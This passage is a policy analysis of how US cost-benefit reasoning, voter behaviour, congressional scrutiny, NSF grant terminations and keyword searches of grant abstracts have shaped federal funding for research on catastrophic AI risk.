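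Earlier calculations also depended heavily on the analyst's assumptions. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the federal judge Richard Posner considered the remote possibility that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. He weighed the benefits of the research against the collider's costs plus the probability of disaster multiplied by the loss. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which examines how a court should handle such a risk, criticised the analysis for lacking any robustness. For the benefits, Posner had used $250 million a year, a figure he admitted he had plucked "out of the air". Wiener (2005), a Duke University law professor, noted in a review of the book that Posner valued each life at $50,000, when the US government was using about $7 million. Posner chose the low figure to show that precautions could be justified even then, which is a fair way to argue, but the two values differ by a factor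 of 140.

Shulman and Thornley reply that their estimates don't have to be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit the available evidence about ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand of them. This thought experiment makes the claim easier to understand but adds no evidence for it, and they concede that a full defence would take more space than they have. They also call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and mention that machine learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the question changed slightly.

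The case for spending is much stronger for pandemics. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 occur about once a century, which makes the yearly risk about 1 percent. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting that risk by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points, would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost less than that, so they can pass a cost-benefit test without any estimate of the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

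AI has no comparable record. A funder could base part of its case on the known costs of cyber-attacks, but those costs would mainly justify work on cyber-attacks. The funder would still have to judge how much that work reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

Wiener defends estimation by arguing that critics should compare it with the alternatives. An official who refuses to estimate and spends nothing has in effect decided that the benefit is smaller than the cost. This is a good reason to attempt the calculation, though a committee may reasonably give the answer little weight.

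### When the stakes are too large

A break-even point of three in a billion is also a problem because advocates for almost any project could claim to meet it. Wiener observed that the lower the probability people are willing to consider, the more catastrophes they can imagine. If every proposal passes, the test doesn't help an NSF officer choose between them.

The problem is worse if the loss has no upper limit. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats the permanent destruction of humanity as an infinite harm. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, so no finite benefit can outweigh the risk. The paper concludes that cost-benefit analysis fails in such cases and that society needs a separate rule of precaution. But an official could use the same reasoning to support opposite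 policies. Slowing AI research might prevent an AI catastrophe, while speeding it up might produce a cure for a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. If each policy has some chance of averting an infinite loss, both have infinite expected benefits and cannot be ranked by comparing them.

Shulman and Thornley count only existing people and value their lives as governments ordinarily do. The loss from a catastrophe is then vast but finite, which largely avoids the problem of costs becoming irrelevant, so a cheap project still beats an expensive one with the same effect. However, their method still depends on tiny probabilities, and a funder would still have to compare the evidence for rival projects.

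The comparison should include the harm a precaution might do. Wiener gives the example of trying to deflect an asteroid and instead breaking it into many pieces, which are more likely to hit the Earth. Interpretability research could, in principle, help developers build more capable systems before anyone knows how to control them. If that raised the risk by more than the research otherwise lowered it, the benefit in the formula would be negative.

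Some scholars would rely less on a single number. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) proposed a precautionary rule for risks that officials cannot quantify, and argued that it would call for great caution about climate change and less about nanotechnology. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* defends calculation as a way to expose inconsistent policies, but adds that "Politics do not form a subset of mathematics." That seems right for AI research, where a calculation can show a legislator that a small programme needs only a very small effect to be worth its cost, but the legislator still has to judge whether the programme would have that effect.

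### Why a sound case may win no votes

Even strong evidence might not be enough to persuade taxpayers that spending on catastrophic risk is justified. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) studies disaster prevention, whose benefits are much easier to measure. It combines records of federal disaster spending, disaster damage and votes in US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control.

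The statistical model in effect compared each county with itself in other elections, so permanent differences between counties, such as having a coastline, could not explain the results. It also adjusted for national swings in each election, the damage each county had suffered, and the share of the county's vote that the president's party had previously won.

Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, and Healy and Malhotra calculated that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

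Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total after they allowed for interest and wear. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average, so the next dollar might prevent less damage if officials had already funded the best projects, but the return could fall a long way and still exceed the cost.

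In a study of natural disasters up to 2004, voters ignored preparedness projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit probably wasn't the main cause. Larger projects did no better. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it met shared needs such as clearing debris. Research on AI risk resembles the spending that won no votes, because the money goes to universities and any protection is spread across the whole population. But this is an analogy, and voters' responses to natural disasters decades earlier are weak evidence of how they treated AI in the 2026 elections.

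Voters sometimes support prevention after a shock. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. But this support can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters ranked flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the true drop was probably smaller than 28 percentage points.

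Wiener calls the neglect of rare, extreme risks the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, but falling catches and rising prices give them warning and time to agree on limits. A rare catastrophe may come without warning and leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener, lists several causes of the neglect of catastrophic risks. One is the "unavailability heuristic": people tend to judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no examples of these disasters to recall. Another is "mass numbing", in which concern fails to grow with the number of victims. The last is "underdeterrence", since the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company if the disaster would also destroy the courts. Wiener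 argues that the public therefore worries less than experts about such risks, though it often worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced. He had noted in 2005, however, that people also overestimate some rare and dreaded risks.

This gives elected officials little reason to defend research on catastrophic AI risk, even if they accept the calculation. They also have little to fear from supporting it if voters treat it like disaster preparedness, because Healy and Malhotra found no significant penalty for that spending either. A member of Congress could probably vote for a $10 million programme, or drop it if a colleague called it a waste of money, without losing an election over it.

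## How lawmakers and political appointees screen AI research

Few voters reward or punish spending on catastrophic risk, so a handful of legislators and officials can decide what happens to it. They may judge a project on scientific merit (whether its methods could answer its question) or on partisan acceptability (whether it suits the party in power). They may also screen for personal association, objecting to a researcher's former employer or donor regardless of the project.

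A scientist would ask whether the hypothetical interpretability team's classifier works better than chance, and could find out by looking at the experiment. The experiment couldn't resolve the concerns of an appointee who reads "false answers" in the title and suspects a plan to police opinions, or of a White House aide who notices that the team's leader used to work for a company the President dislikes.

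### The House Science Committee's letter to NIST

Three days after President Biden signed his AI order in October 2023, NIST officials told House Science Committee staff that they planned to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. A spokeswoman for the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, described this briefing to Politico for its December 2023 article *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. She said lawmakers grew more concerned when NIST did not mention the plan at a public session in November or at another staff briefing in December.

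On 14 December six members of the committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director. Lucas and Lofgren led the letter, and Obernolte and Foushee signed it, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. The six members called AI safety findings "often self-referential" and said the work lacked the quality that comes from answering expert criticism. They also said that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions, and that some groups hid behind secrecy or gave no evidence for their claims.

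They cited the Statement on AI Risk as an example of a claim without evidence. The non-profit Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement, signed by many AI scientists and executives, in May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement is a weak example of bad research because it reports no research and so had no methods for a reviewer to correct. It shows what a number of experts believed. The members were right, though, that a list of signatures is little evidence of how large the risk is.

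The lawmakers' point about testing was stronger. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*, they wanted NIST to avoid funding evaluation methods that lack validity, among other things. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers forty-five of fifty test questions about viruses. That could mean it would help someone build a weapon, or only that it has learned the contents of a textbook anyone can buy. To tell the difference, researchers would have to compare people working with the chatbot against similar people working without it.

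The members asked NIST to choose recipients openly and hold them to the standards of other federal research. They also warned that developing good tests of trustworthiness "could itself take years." They are probably right, but an agency that waited for mature tests would have offered no assessment of the models companies released in the meantime.

### What happened to the RAND award

The letter named neither of the two groups. Two people told Politico anonymously that one was the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation that does much of its work for the government. In a footnote, the members also criticised a RAND report on AI and biological attacks for not having gone through academic peer review.

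NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made". RAND's spokeswoman said the committee had misrepresented the report. She said it had passed RAND's usual quality checks, including peer review. Techno Artists News' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a reworded repost of an updated version of the Politico article, includes her reply. She and the committee may have meant different things by "peer review". RAND arranges the review of its own reports, whereas a journal's editor doesn't work for the authors' employer and can refuse to publish.

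RAND's next publication on the subject supports its defence. In January 2024 it reported an experiment in which small teams planned an imaginary biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. With so few teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and it covered only 2023 models. But it included the internet-only comparison that a valid test needs, and an organisation intent on exaggerating the danger would have had little reason to publish the result.

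It is unclear whether RAND received the NIST money. In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* still described the grant as a potential one. That month Congress cut NIST's research account by $33 million. NIST (2024) told the House Science Committee that it took $12.3 million of this from grants and similar awards, mostly from money it had not yet awarded. A grant still under discussion would have been easy to drop, although NIST also said it had tried to protect emerging technologies. Neither organisation seems to have announced an award. The letter or the budget cut may have stopped it, or the plan may never have got that far.

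The signatories did not ask NIST to stop studying catastrophic risk. Nine months later their committee approved nine AI bills, which Hendrix (2024) lists in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. One concerned screening orders for synthetic DNA to help prevent people from making dangerous pathogens. Obernolte later sponsored H.R. 9363, which would write CAISI into law.

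Still, a demand for sound measurement favours some risks over others. When Lucas asked NIST in 2024 to justify a $50 million request that was mostly for the AI Safety Institute, the agency listed what the institute would test: cyber operations, synthetic content, AI systems' use of tools, harm to individuals and communities, and help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological development. NIST didn't say why the list left out loss of control, but a tester can check whether a model finds a known software flaw, while experts don't agree on what would show that a future system will resist correction.

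### "Censorship" and the NSF terminations

In February 2024 the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government accused the National Science Foundation (NSF) of funding AI tools to censor Americans. They objected mainly to a programme that paid universities and non-profits to build software for spotting and answering false claims online. The staff had obtained notes in which a University of Michigan team told NSF that its tool would help social media companies by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship".

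The phrase was damaging, and the team had chosen it. The worry about free speech also had some basis, since software that flags falsehoods relies on somebody's judgement of what is false, and a company could use it to remove lawful posts. But the Judiciary staff objected mainly to the tools' purpose, and a more accurate tool would have worried them at least as much. NSF replied that it does not censor anyone and that Congress had told it to study the subject. A law that President Trump signed in December 2020 does direct NSF to support research on manipulated media.

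By spring 2025 Trump was back in office and Republicans held both chambers. On 18 April NSF announced it was ending awards "not aligned with NSF's priorities", including awards on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and on misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Statement on NSF Terminating Awards*, 2025). In its statement of priorities, NSF also said it would not fund research aimed at combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. The agency's director presented the changes as a response to priorities set by Congress, which Lofgren said "could not be further from the truth". In a letter the day before, House Science Committee Democrats (2025) had called it "galling" to threaten projects that had already passed merit review.

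NSF went on to end more than 1,500 grants, and science education lost the most. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* reports that on 8 May Lofgren and other Democrats asked the agency to create an appeals process for people whose grants it had ended.

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of the AI grants among those NSF ended, and one would be hard to make because some projects are difficult to classify. A project that trains software to recognise false news stories is clearly AI research. A summer course that teaches girls to program a chatbot might count as AI or as education, and NSF could have ended it for its focus on girls rather than its connection to AI. Based on the announced reasons, the most likely losses were research on AI and misinformation, and research on whether software treats racial groups unequally, if an official read it as DEI. Neither reason covers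 research on models that deceive their overseers or help someone make a weapon.

### The "woke AI" order and the grants order

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It governs the language models that agencies buy, not research grants. Vendors must supply models that are truthful about facts and ideologically neutral, and the order gives DEI as its main example of an ideology that distorts answers. The hypothetical team could even quote the order, because a tool that warns of false answers supports its requirement for truthfulness. The order would be much less useful to a team measuring whether a model gives worse medical advice to Black patients.

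The AI Action Plan, released the same day, recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST had already made similar edits to an agreement with its research partners. Yet the plan also recommends more research on interpretability, AI control systems and robustness, which is relevant to other AI risks.

Executive Order 14332 followed on 7 August, as the Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2025) reported. It gives political appointees power over solicitations and awards, and bars grants from promoting racial preferences, the denial that humans have two sexes, illegal immigration, or "anti-American values". AI safety is not on the list, but the order doesn't define anti-American values, so an appointee could apply the phrase to research that finds dangerous faults in American companies' models.

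The order also directs agencies to spread grants over many recipients and avoid favouring "repeat players". This may well be fair, but it could hurt research on loss of control, because few university groups have experience of it and the same ones will keep applying.

It is hard to find out how appointees use these powers on a particular grant. In July 2025, nearly 150 NSF employees signed a letter to Lofgren alleging political interference in merit review, among other complaints, according to San José Spotlight. In 2026, White House budget director Russell Vought told a House member that his office works with agencies "policy official to policy official" to avoid funding "nonsense", but that the agencies' own officials make the decisions, FedScoop reported.

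At a hearing on 22 July 2026, Whitesides asked Kratsios whether anyone at the White House science office played a part in individual NSF grants. Kratsios said no. Whitesides then asked about groups of grants, and Kratsios said he was not familiar with what a grouping of a grant decision was. In August, Lofgren and Whitesides wrote back that, according to press reports and their own sources, his office was influencing NSF's funding notices and "potentially" some grant decisions (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Lofgren, Whitesides Demand Transparency on OSTP Initiative Funded with NSF Money*, 2026). They didn't identify their sources or any AI project that had been harmed, so outsiders cannot check the accusation.

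### What judges and Congress restored

Some researchers got their money back, though mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. In the summer of 2025 NSF suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), after the administration accused the university of tolerating antisemitism and other discrimination. The suspensions applied regardless of research subject and included grants for pure mathematics. In August a judge ordered NSF to restore the grants, according to AIP's *FYI This Week*. In November a judge temporarily barred the administration from fining the University of California or cutting its funding, and wrote that the White House's pressure campaign violated the First Amendment. The administration had wanted nearly $1.2 billion from UCLA in return for the grants, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 24, 2025* (2025).

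In August 2025 the Supreme Court let the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, go ahead with terminating grants. Most of the justices thought that claims for money under a cancelled grant probably belonged in a separate court that hears contract disputes with the government. A researcher with a good argument that a termination was unlawful may therefore still lose a year finding the right court, and few three-year projects can keep their staff that long without pay.

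Congress rejected the administration's proposed cut to NSF for fiscal 2026, but a budget does not restore terminated grants, and NSF was slow to spend the new money. By mid-April 2026 it had made 613 awards in the fiscal year, about 20 percent of the usual number by that date in fiscal 2021 to 2024, according to APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026). The dollars awarded were about a third of the usual amount, and every NSF directorate was behind. In August, Lofgren and Whitesides said the agency was 30 to 40 percent behind the previous year's pace. Citing a report in *Nature*, they also said $300 million had gone from NSF's mathematics and physical sciences directorate to a programme led by the White House.

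That delay could have stopped an AI safety proposal from being funded even if no one objected to AI safety. The applicant would have known only that they had not received a decision.

### Collin Burns and Paul Christiano

Disputes about researchers' associations have centred on the AI Safety Institute and its successor, CAISI. In early 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo reportedly wanted Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, for a senior post at the institute. VentureBeat, citing two anonymous sources, reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the possible appointment. The staff feared that his ties to longtermism and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, would compromise the institute's objectivity. None of the objections in the article concerned a mistake in his research.

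Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on weapons. He also sympathised with NIST scientists who were uneasy about testing for "hypothetical risks". Raimondo made the appointment anyway, and NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names Christiano as head of AI safety.

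Two years later, in April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI, but the White House reportedly objected and he lost the post. Burns had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration after telling the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

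The *Washington Post*, citing anonymous sources, reported that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the passage. MeriTalk's summary of the *Post* report adds that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised where he had worked.

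The Commerce Department gave a different account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the conservative *Daily Signal*, reports that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had "decided to move in a different direction". According to a note at the end of the article, an earlier version described Burns as leaving CAISI.

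These accounts conflict over whether Burns had really started the job, and the department never gave a motive. Only the *Post* offers a specific explanation, which fits the timing and the quarrel with Anthropic but relies on anonymous sources. Burns's LinkedIn profile listed his Anthropic job, so the Commerce Department presumably knew about it when it chose him. If so, the objection probably came from elsewhere in the government.

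If the *Post* was right, the administration rejected a former Anthropic employee, but it doesn't seem to have objected to the risks Burns knew about. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration was seeking wider access that same month to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, and that the White House called a meeting with the company's chief executive "productive and constructive".

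Even so, CAISI lost a specialist in loss of control over AI. Burns is known for a 2022 paper on using a language model's internal activity to tell whether a statement is true, which is close to what the hypothetical team wants to do. At OpenAI he worked on whether a weaker system can supervise a stronger one.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Fall resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment had always been temporary, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre until it found a successor. A centre that has three leaders in four months will struggle to begin research that takes years, regardless of their views on catastrophic risk.

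### Objections to donors' money

RAND came under suspicion partly because of another funder, Open Philanthropy, which gave it more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Politico's sources said that members and staff of the House Science Committee disliked this connection as well as the quality of the research, so concern about the connection may have motivated a letter that mentioned only merit and open process.

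Some of the critics were researchers who care most about harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, a concern more common on the left. They argued that effective altruists exaggerate catastrophic risks for which there is little evidence. They also suspected that the movement's ties to leading AI companies served to weaken those companies' competitors or to distract regulators from present harms. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told Politico that ideological views were being "wrapped up in scientific language" to control what AI governance means.

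Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, attacked the same donor, Open Philanthropy, for nearly the opposite reason. Cruz, who also compiled a list of NSF grants he considered ideological, wrote to RAND in September 2024 as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He noted that RAND had helped draft Biden's AI order, that its president sat on a trust overseeing Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy had given it $16 million. He concluded that RAND was helping the government control speech through "woke AI 'safety' standards" and demanded a list of its federal grants and contracts on misinformation or AI.

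Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, so Cruz was wrong to call it the charitable arm of the AI companies. But the personal and financial ties he described were mostly real, and the press kept reporting on them. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* used government records to criticise the hiring of AI staff in Biden's White House under Jason Matheny, who later became RAND's president.

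RAND could not have satisfied both groups by changing what it studied. If it had given up research on misinformation, Cruz would have had less to object to, but the critics of effective altruism would have seen even more of its work go to catastrophic risks. The open competition that the House Science Committee wanted would have helped more, because rival teams could have bid and outside reviewers could have compared the plans. The donor would still have influenced which questions RAND thinks worth asking.

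### Which AI risks lost out

Partisan screening mostly affected research on misinformation and DEI, and probably some research into biased software. Of the three kinds of screening, only this one has a long public record of cancelled work, and the reasons NSF gave don't extend to research on weapons or loss of control. Leaders of both parties on the House China Committee even wanted a larger role for the AI Safety Institute.

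The merit screen is hardest to pass for research on loss of control, the risk that scientists find most difficult to test for. The only grant it may have stopped was reportedly planned for RAND, and the subject of that grant isn't public. Screening by association removed someone who knew a great deal about loss of control because of an unrelated dispute.

No catastrophic-risk grant stands out among the reported terminations. Lofgren and her colleagues had good reason to publicise one, since news that the government had cancelled research on AI-assisted bioweapons would have helped their case. But there were few such grants. If NSF had 20 grants on catastrophic AI risk and ended 3 percent of all its grants at random, the chance that all 20 survived would be better than even. Their apparent survival is therefore weak evidence that anyone chose to protect them.

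The categories also overlap. Software that detects a forged video of a president announcing a missile launch would count as misinformation research at NSF, but it might also help prevent a war. If NSF ended such a project, a tally by label would not count it as a loss to catastrophic-risk research.

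## How public records and keyword searches change what researchers write

A reporter or a legislator's aide can search thousands of award abstracts for a single word in a few seconds. Researchers know this, so they have a reason to avoid words that a hostile reader might search for, even when those words describe the project accurately.

### What outsiders can see

NSF publishes each award's title, abstract, amount, dates, institution and lead researcher. The description also appears on USAspending.gov, the federal government's public spending database. The news organisation ProPublica pointed out in 2025 that expert reviewers see far more, including data, references and the applicants' qualifications.

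Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to ask a federal agency for records it hasn't published. The law has nine exemptions, four of which matter most for research grants. Exemption 3 covers records that another law keeps confidential. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as details of an unreleased model that a company has lent to a university team. Exemption 5 lets officials withhold internal advice, which usually includes peer reviewers' comments and early drafts of a solicitation. Exemption 6 protects personal privacy.

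If the hypothetical interpretability team wins its grant, a journalist can request the full proposal, and NSF will normally release it after removing the private and confidential parts. If the team loses, NSF generally withholds the proposal. It has good reasons to, since a rival could take the idea and a public rejection could hurt a young researcher's career, but outsiders then can't compare funded proposals with declined ones. In 1981 a federal appeals court ordered the release of the names of unsuccessful applicants for federal cancer grants to a doctor who suspected reviewers of bias against unorthodox ideas. But no one could learn from the names alone what the applicants had proposed, and anyone who suspected NSF of turning down research on loss of control would have the same difficulty.

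FOIA also covers officials' emails, subject to the same exemptions. State public-records laws usually cover the staff of public universities, so a researcher at the University of Michigan has to assume that strangers may read emails about a grant. The risk is lower for a researcher at Stanford, which is private. Some requests focus more on people than on projects. In late 2024 America First Legal, a conservative non-profit, sued NSF over its officials' employment records, according to a report by House Science Committee Democrats.

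### How Senate staff searched 32,198 grants

In October 2024 Ted Cruz's staff on the Senate Commerce Committee published a report on NSF grants that, in their view, promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist" ideas about class struggle. They first counted the most common words and phrases in NSF's project descriptions and picked out those they associated with DEI. Terms from two existing DEI glossaries brought the list to 699 keywords. The staff then wrote a program to search for these keywords, along with misspellings and variants. Their appendix gives the number of grants left after each step.

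| Step | Grants left |
|---|---|
| Download descriptions of NSF grants awarded between 20 January 2021 and 4 April 2024 from USAspending.gov | 32,198 |
| Remove grants with no keyword | 29,099 |
| Remove grants with only one keyword | 25,981 |
| Sort keywords into five categories (status, social justice, gender, race, environmental justice) and require some to form a phrase, so that "cultural bias" counts but "cultural" and "bias" far apart do not | 12,295 |
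| Again remove grants with only one keyword | 6,580 |
| Remove grants that use a word in an innocent sense, such as the diversity of black holes | 3,514 |
| Read 1,461 grants individually, including all those above $1 million, and remove 31 | 3,483 |

The remaining grants were worth $2.05 billion, and the staff concluded that more than a tenth of NSF's grants under Biden had gone to "questionable projects". Cruz did not release the list of grants until February 2025. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*, he called on Congress to "end the politicization of NSF funding".

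Nine in ten grants contained at least one keyword, so keywords alone hardly distinguished one grant from another. The staff narrowed the set mostly through the phrase rules and their own judgement about which uses were innocent. House Science Committee Democrats complained that the staff had not published their code or formulas, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

Cruz's staff also claimed that DEI projects grew from 0.29 percent of new grants in 2021 to 27 percent in 2024. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a much gentler rise in similar vocabulary, with at least one of 235 terms appearing in 29.2 percent of NSF awards from 2015 to 2019 and in 38.4 percent from 2023 to 2024. The two measures aren't equivalent, because the staff required several keywords and applied further filters. Still, a ninetyfold increase in three years is so large that changes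 in the database, such as longer descriptions, may explain part of it.

### The errors

The staff read 1,461 grants and found that 31 of them, about 2 percent, did not belong on the list by the staff's own standards. House Science Committee Democrats extrapolated from this to more than 70 errors. Their total seems to include the 31 grants the staff had already removed, since the same rate gives about 44 errors among the 2,053 grants that nobody read individually.

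Outside readers easily found mistakes in Sen. Ted Cruz's list of "woke" science. ProPublica asked an OpenAI model to look for "woke" themes in all of the roughly 3,500 project descriptions, and its reporters read many of the summaries in which the model had found none. One described a $470,000 study of how mint plants evolved and spread. It apparently matched on "diversify", which referred to the plants, and "female", which referred to a young scientist on the team. A project on sensors for infectious diseases used "POC" to mean "point of care", but the staff had listed it as an abbreviation for "people of color". WBHM's *Sen. Ted Cruz's list of 'woke' science includes self-driving cars* reported that the list also included a live eclipse broadcast for middle-school pupils.

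The Democrats also found that 14 percent of the descriptions were duplicates. Universities that work on one project often receive separate awards with the same abstract, so the duplicates don't necessarily inflate the dollar total, but they make the number of projects look larger than it was.

A more important dispute concerns the "broader impacts" part of each abstract. Since 2010 a law has required NSF to consider how a project would serve seven public goals, including wider participation in science by women and under-represented groups. In an April 2025 letter, House Science Committee Democrats told NSF's director that most of the flagged grants had been flagged because of this material. One of their examples was a study of how fluid moves around the brain during a concussion, whose researchers had also promised an annual Girl Scouts day and outreach to minority pupils. Taxpayers pay for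 the outreach too, but Cruz's staff counted the whole grant towards the $2.05 billion, and the outreach was probably a small part of the cost.

Some researchers had not written the words that got their grants flagged. A team studying flood control in Houston found that "socioeconomic" and "equal opportunity" may have come from a standard description that NSF wrote for the funding programme during Trump's first term. ProPublica found the same text in more than two dozen other grants on the list.

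### AI grants and the word "bias"

The 699 keywords included "biased", "biases" and "biased towards", but not "bias" on its own. Machine-learning researchers often use these words in senses unrelated to prejudice. One flagged grant concerned image-recognition systems that were "strongly biased towards seeing image textures rather than geometric shapes". Such a system might recognise a cat by its fur and miss the outline of its body.

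The House Democrats calculated that awards mentioning artificial intelligence accounted for $217 million of the list, about a tenth of the total, though the AI content may not have caused the matches. The largest grant on the list, $29 million, went to a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois whose director said he did not know why the staff had flagged it. Other matches were what the staff were looking for, such as a $5 million project on "gendered racial equity in artificial intelligence education".

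The keyword list has no terms for catastrophic AI risk, such as "alignment", "extinction", "deception" or "loss of control". The hypothetical team's abstract could still have matched by accident. It might say that a classifier can "discriminate" between true and false answers, and that the model is "biased towards" whatever the user hopes to hear. Both terms are on the list, and a sentence about recruiting women to the laboratory would add a third. The later filters might have removed the grant, but the team could not have known that in advance.

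The list mattered more once officials began to use similar ones. According to the House Democrats, NSF's leaders told staff in early 2025 to review about 10,000 grants that contained certain keywords, all of which also appeared on Cruz's list. The head of a non-profit that tracked the cancellations told The New York Times (2025) that many of the awards NSF then terminated had been on the list too. One researcher told Undark (2025) that just being on it was "scary". In March 2025 NSF advised applicants on its website not to avoid particular words, but applicants who had seen colleagues lose their grants had good reason to ignore that advice.

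### What researchers did after an earlier list

The best evidence on how scientists respond to political scrutiny of their grants comes from a dispute over sex research. In July 2003 Representative Patrick Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of which concerned sexual behaviour. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. That October a congressional aide mistakenly sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and nobody lost funding.

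In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers the critics had named and then sent a survey to all 162. Eighty-two (51 percent) replied.

| Reported response | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from titles and abstracts of later applications | 51% |
| Dropped studies or did not renew them | 17% |
| Reframed studies to make them less politically sensitive | 7% |

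One respondent wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Others made larger changes. One switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying sexual health among married heterosexual couples. Four of the 82 respondents changed jobs or left the country, and one of those four left academic research.

Most respondents believed that NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only about a third thought that their own chances had fallen. According to Kempner, this was because they expected careful wording to protect them. NIH staff often recommended such wording, and a few researchers said that the staff's suggestions came close to asking for a different project, so changes in wording could end up altering the research.

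The survey asked respondents to recall events from up to three years earlier, and Kempner wrote that it could not show that the controversy caused the changes. Researchers who felt most affected may have been more eager to reply, or too afraid to. Three people refused to take part because they feared a subpoena for the data, while eight were openly enthusiastic. Even if none of the non-respondents changed anything, about 26 percent of the 162 would have removed words and 9 percent would have dropped studies, which are substantial shares given that nobody had lost a grant.

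Other scientists, like politicians, can influence what researchers write. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a 2023 review, cites surveys in which 9 to 25 percent of academics, and 43 percent of PhD students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings. An AI researcher who leaves "extinction" out of an abstract may therefore be more worried about sceptical reviewers than about politicians.

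### Changes in wording since 2017

Evidence from Trump's first term is thin. In November 2017, NPR reported that the number of NSF grants with "climate change" in the title or summary had fallen sharply that year. Researchers may have avoided the phrase, or the NSF may have funded less climate research, and the count can't distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence from 2025 is much better, because Xie and colleagues followed the same NIH projects from one year to the next. Of the 5,461 continuing projects whose 2024 summaries contained at least one of the 235 terms, 39.7 percent had none of those terms in their 2025 summaries. The figure for the previous year was 0.08 percent.

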